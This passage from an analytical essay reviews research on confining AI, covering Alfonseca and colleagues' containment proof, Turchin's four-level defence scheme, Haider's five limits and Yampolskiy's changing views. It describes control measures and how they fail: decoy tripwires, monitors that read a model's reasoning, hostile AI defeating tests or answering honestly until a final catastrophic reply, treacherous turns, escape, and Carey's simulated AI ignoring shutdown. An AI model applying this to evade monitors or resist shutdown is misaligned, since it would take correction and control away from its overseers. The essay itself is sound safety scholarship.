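The proof relies on a perfect box. Its third step works only because T, which can be any program, cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues also wrote that a harm checker would have to simulate the AI "in an isolated situation". A Turing machine is isolated by definition, but a real computer affects its surroundings, for example through its heat and its fan. The proof therefore does not show that anyone can build such a box, but it gives no reason to think that they can't.

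Alfonseca and colleagues also required more than safety, because their strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker could spend an hour on each program and block whatever it had not proved safe by then. It would block many harmless programs, but no theorem rules it out. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the six researchers, says the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That claim is too strong if people will accept false alarms.

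Yampolskiy's safe questions avoid the prediction in another way, because the keepers consider both answers in advance. Whether either answer would do harm depends on facts about medicine or engineering, which computability theory does not cover.

The theorem matters more for the decision to release an AI. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a perfectly contained AI that experts test before deciding whether to release it, a decision on which Chalmers and Yampolskiy had disagreed. No test can sort all possible AIs correctly, which gives some support to Yampolskiy's refusal to release one, but the keepers have to judge only the AI they have confined.

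The journal version also changed "containment" to "total" containment, and acknowledged that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. That error rate may not apply to a confined AI, because a test that is wrong about one random program in a million may be wrong every time about a program that a hostile AI has written to pass it.

### Turchin's four levels of defence

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, accepted that confinement would eventually fail and looked for the best that it could do before then. He collected more than 50 ideas, drawing on Yampolskiy's 2012 article and the later containment papers, and arranged them in four levels modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power station:

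1. The makers design the AI so that it fails safely.
2. They limit its abilities and watch for a *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI starts to act against its owners. Automatic circuit breakers shut it down if, for example, it tries to read a decoy copy of its source code.
3. They isolate it from the outside world. This is the box in the usual sense.
4. If it gets out, they try to stop it from a distance. One idea is to publish a string of numbers that gives the AI its maximum reward, so that it has nothing left to pursue.

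Turchin relied mainly on the second level. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so he hoped that a monitor could catch that decision. He noted that the machine-learning systems of 2021 had no readable stream of thought. Some later models write out their reasoning, and in 2026 OpenAI found signs of its agents' misbehaviour there, but only after the attack. Turchin thought that if the makers need the third level, they have probably already failed. He put the chance that the box itself would stop a malevolent AI at "something like 10 per cent".

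Turchin's estimate for the whole system is far more optimistic. If about 30 measures each fail independently 90 per cent of the time, all of them fail only 4.2 per cent of the time. As with the layered containers of 2016, this figure depends on the measures failing independently. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI can defeat every measure, adding more measures cannot bring the failure rate below 20 per cent. He mentioned a similar objection by Yudkowsky, and claimed only that the system could contain an AI at around human level. He did not expect it to hold a superintelligence, so he wanted to use it to stop an AI from improving itself into one.

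Turchin also suggested using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, people can ask 1,000 questions with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. This reasoning works for accidental errors, but a hostile AI could answer 999 questions honestly and cause the catastrophe with the last. Turchin guessed that an AI equal to about ten people working together would be useful and still controllable, and that one equal to more than 1,000 would break most of the defences. He called the lower number an intuitive bet.

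Turchin's list includes "safe questions", but he used the term differently from Yampolskiy. In Turchin's version, the AI's keepers might ask what it would do if it had a certain goal, instead of giving it that goal. The reply could be a long and persuasive plan, whereas Yampolskiy's protocol limits the harm by restricting the answers.

### Haider's five limits

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combined the halting argument with four others against "complete control", defined as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. This is a very high standard, and even the chess program's actions cannot be fully predicted. The paper cites Yampolskiy's 2022 article and a later survey of impossibility results that he co-wrote, but nothing from 2011 or 2012.

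Haider's argument from *incompleteness* comes from the 2022 article. If somebody orders an AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. This shows that no machine can carry out every order, but a human servant can't obey that one either. A boxed AI that ignores the order is no more dangerous than before.

*Indeterminacy* means that nobody can reduce morality to a complete set of rules, and *incorrigibility* means that an AI may resist correction or shutdown. As evidence of incorrigibility, Haider cited a simulation by Ryan Carey in which a badly specified reward led an AI to ignore shutdown commands. Both are good reasons to doubt that developers can give a machine reliable values. They are weaker objections to confinement, which people want because they distrust the machine's values. If the AI cannot reach the power switch, its operators do not need its cooperation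 to shut it down.

Haider used Löb's theorem to argue for *unverifiability*, concluding that an AI cannot reliably prove its own safety. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had raised the theorem as an obstacle to safety proofs in 2012. But the theorem does not rule out a direct proof that a particular program never opens a network connection.

The last limit, *incomputability*, is the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues. Haider summarises it as the claim that every effective containment strategy would have to simulate the AI's behaviour in all possible scenarios. This is true of strategies that rely on predicting what the AI will do, but not of barriers that restrict it without prediction. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and spending the money on monitoring, human oversight and early detection of harmful behaviour. This advice does not depend on the proofs, and few people who build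 containers would dispute it.

### What changed in Yampolskiy's position

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), evidently an early version of Yampolskiy's 2022 article against the controllability of AI, was in circulation by August 2020. In the 2022 article, he distinguished four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for orders, because it believes the passenger needs exercise.

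Yampolskiy argued that people lose safety at one end of this range and control at the other, and can never fully have both. The car example makes this plausible, but a trade-off does not show that every compromise is unacceptable. Yampolskiy himself wrote that a system with limited abilities could be "very beneficial" and carry only a limited risk.

Yampolskiy chose to consider the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that whoever solves it can also handle the easier ones. But even if nobody can control such a machine, people may still be able to control a weaker one. He gave the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which anyone can verify from its source code.

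Yampolskiy's 2022 article repeats the claim from his 2011 survey of a "general consensus" against confinement, but his reasoning around it had changed. He had earlier pointed out that nobody had proved restriction impossible. In 2022 he complained that nobody had proved control possible, and he wanted such a proof before people invested in the problem. He had also once compared AI boxes to prisons, which are worth having even though some inmates escape, but he now wrote that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's survival is concerned.

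If partial safety is worthless, then a box that may fail is worthless too. Yet in his essay on containment, online by June 2022, Yampolskiy still hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Just the month before, he had published the article arguing that no such solution exists. The conflict may be due to the essay staying close to the 2012 text.

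Time can be valuable even without a permanent solution, since people go on living in the meantime, but Yampolskiy did not make that argument in either text.

In about September 2026, Yampolskiy still held that measures such as boxing "only buy time", according to the notes for *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification. The notes list his odds of AI causing human extinction as above 99 per cent and describe the figure as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast". But a box without a guarantee may hold for a long time. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the cumulative chance of failure would take about 460 years to reach 99 per cent.

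His view of boxes has therefore changed mainly in emphasis. He has treated them as a way to buy time since 2011, but no longer expects that time to produce a full solution. He seems to have changed his mind about bans, which he dismissed as unworkable in 2011. The topics listed in the podcast notes include a permanent ban instead of a pause, with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as a model for international agreement.
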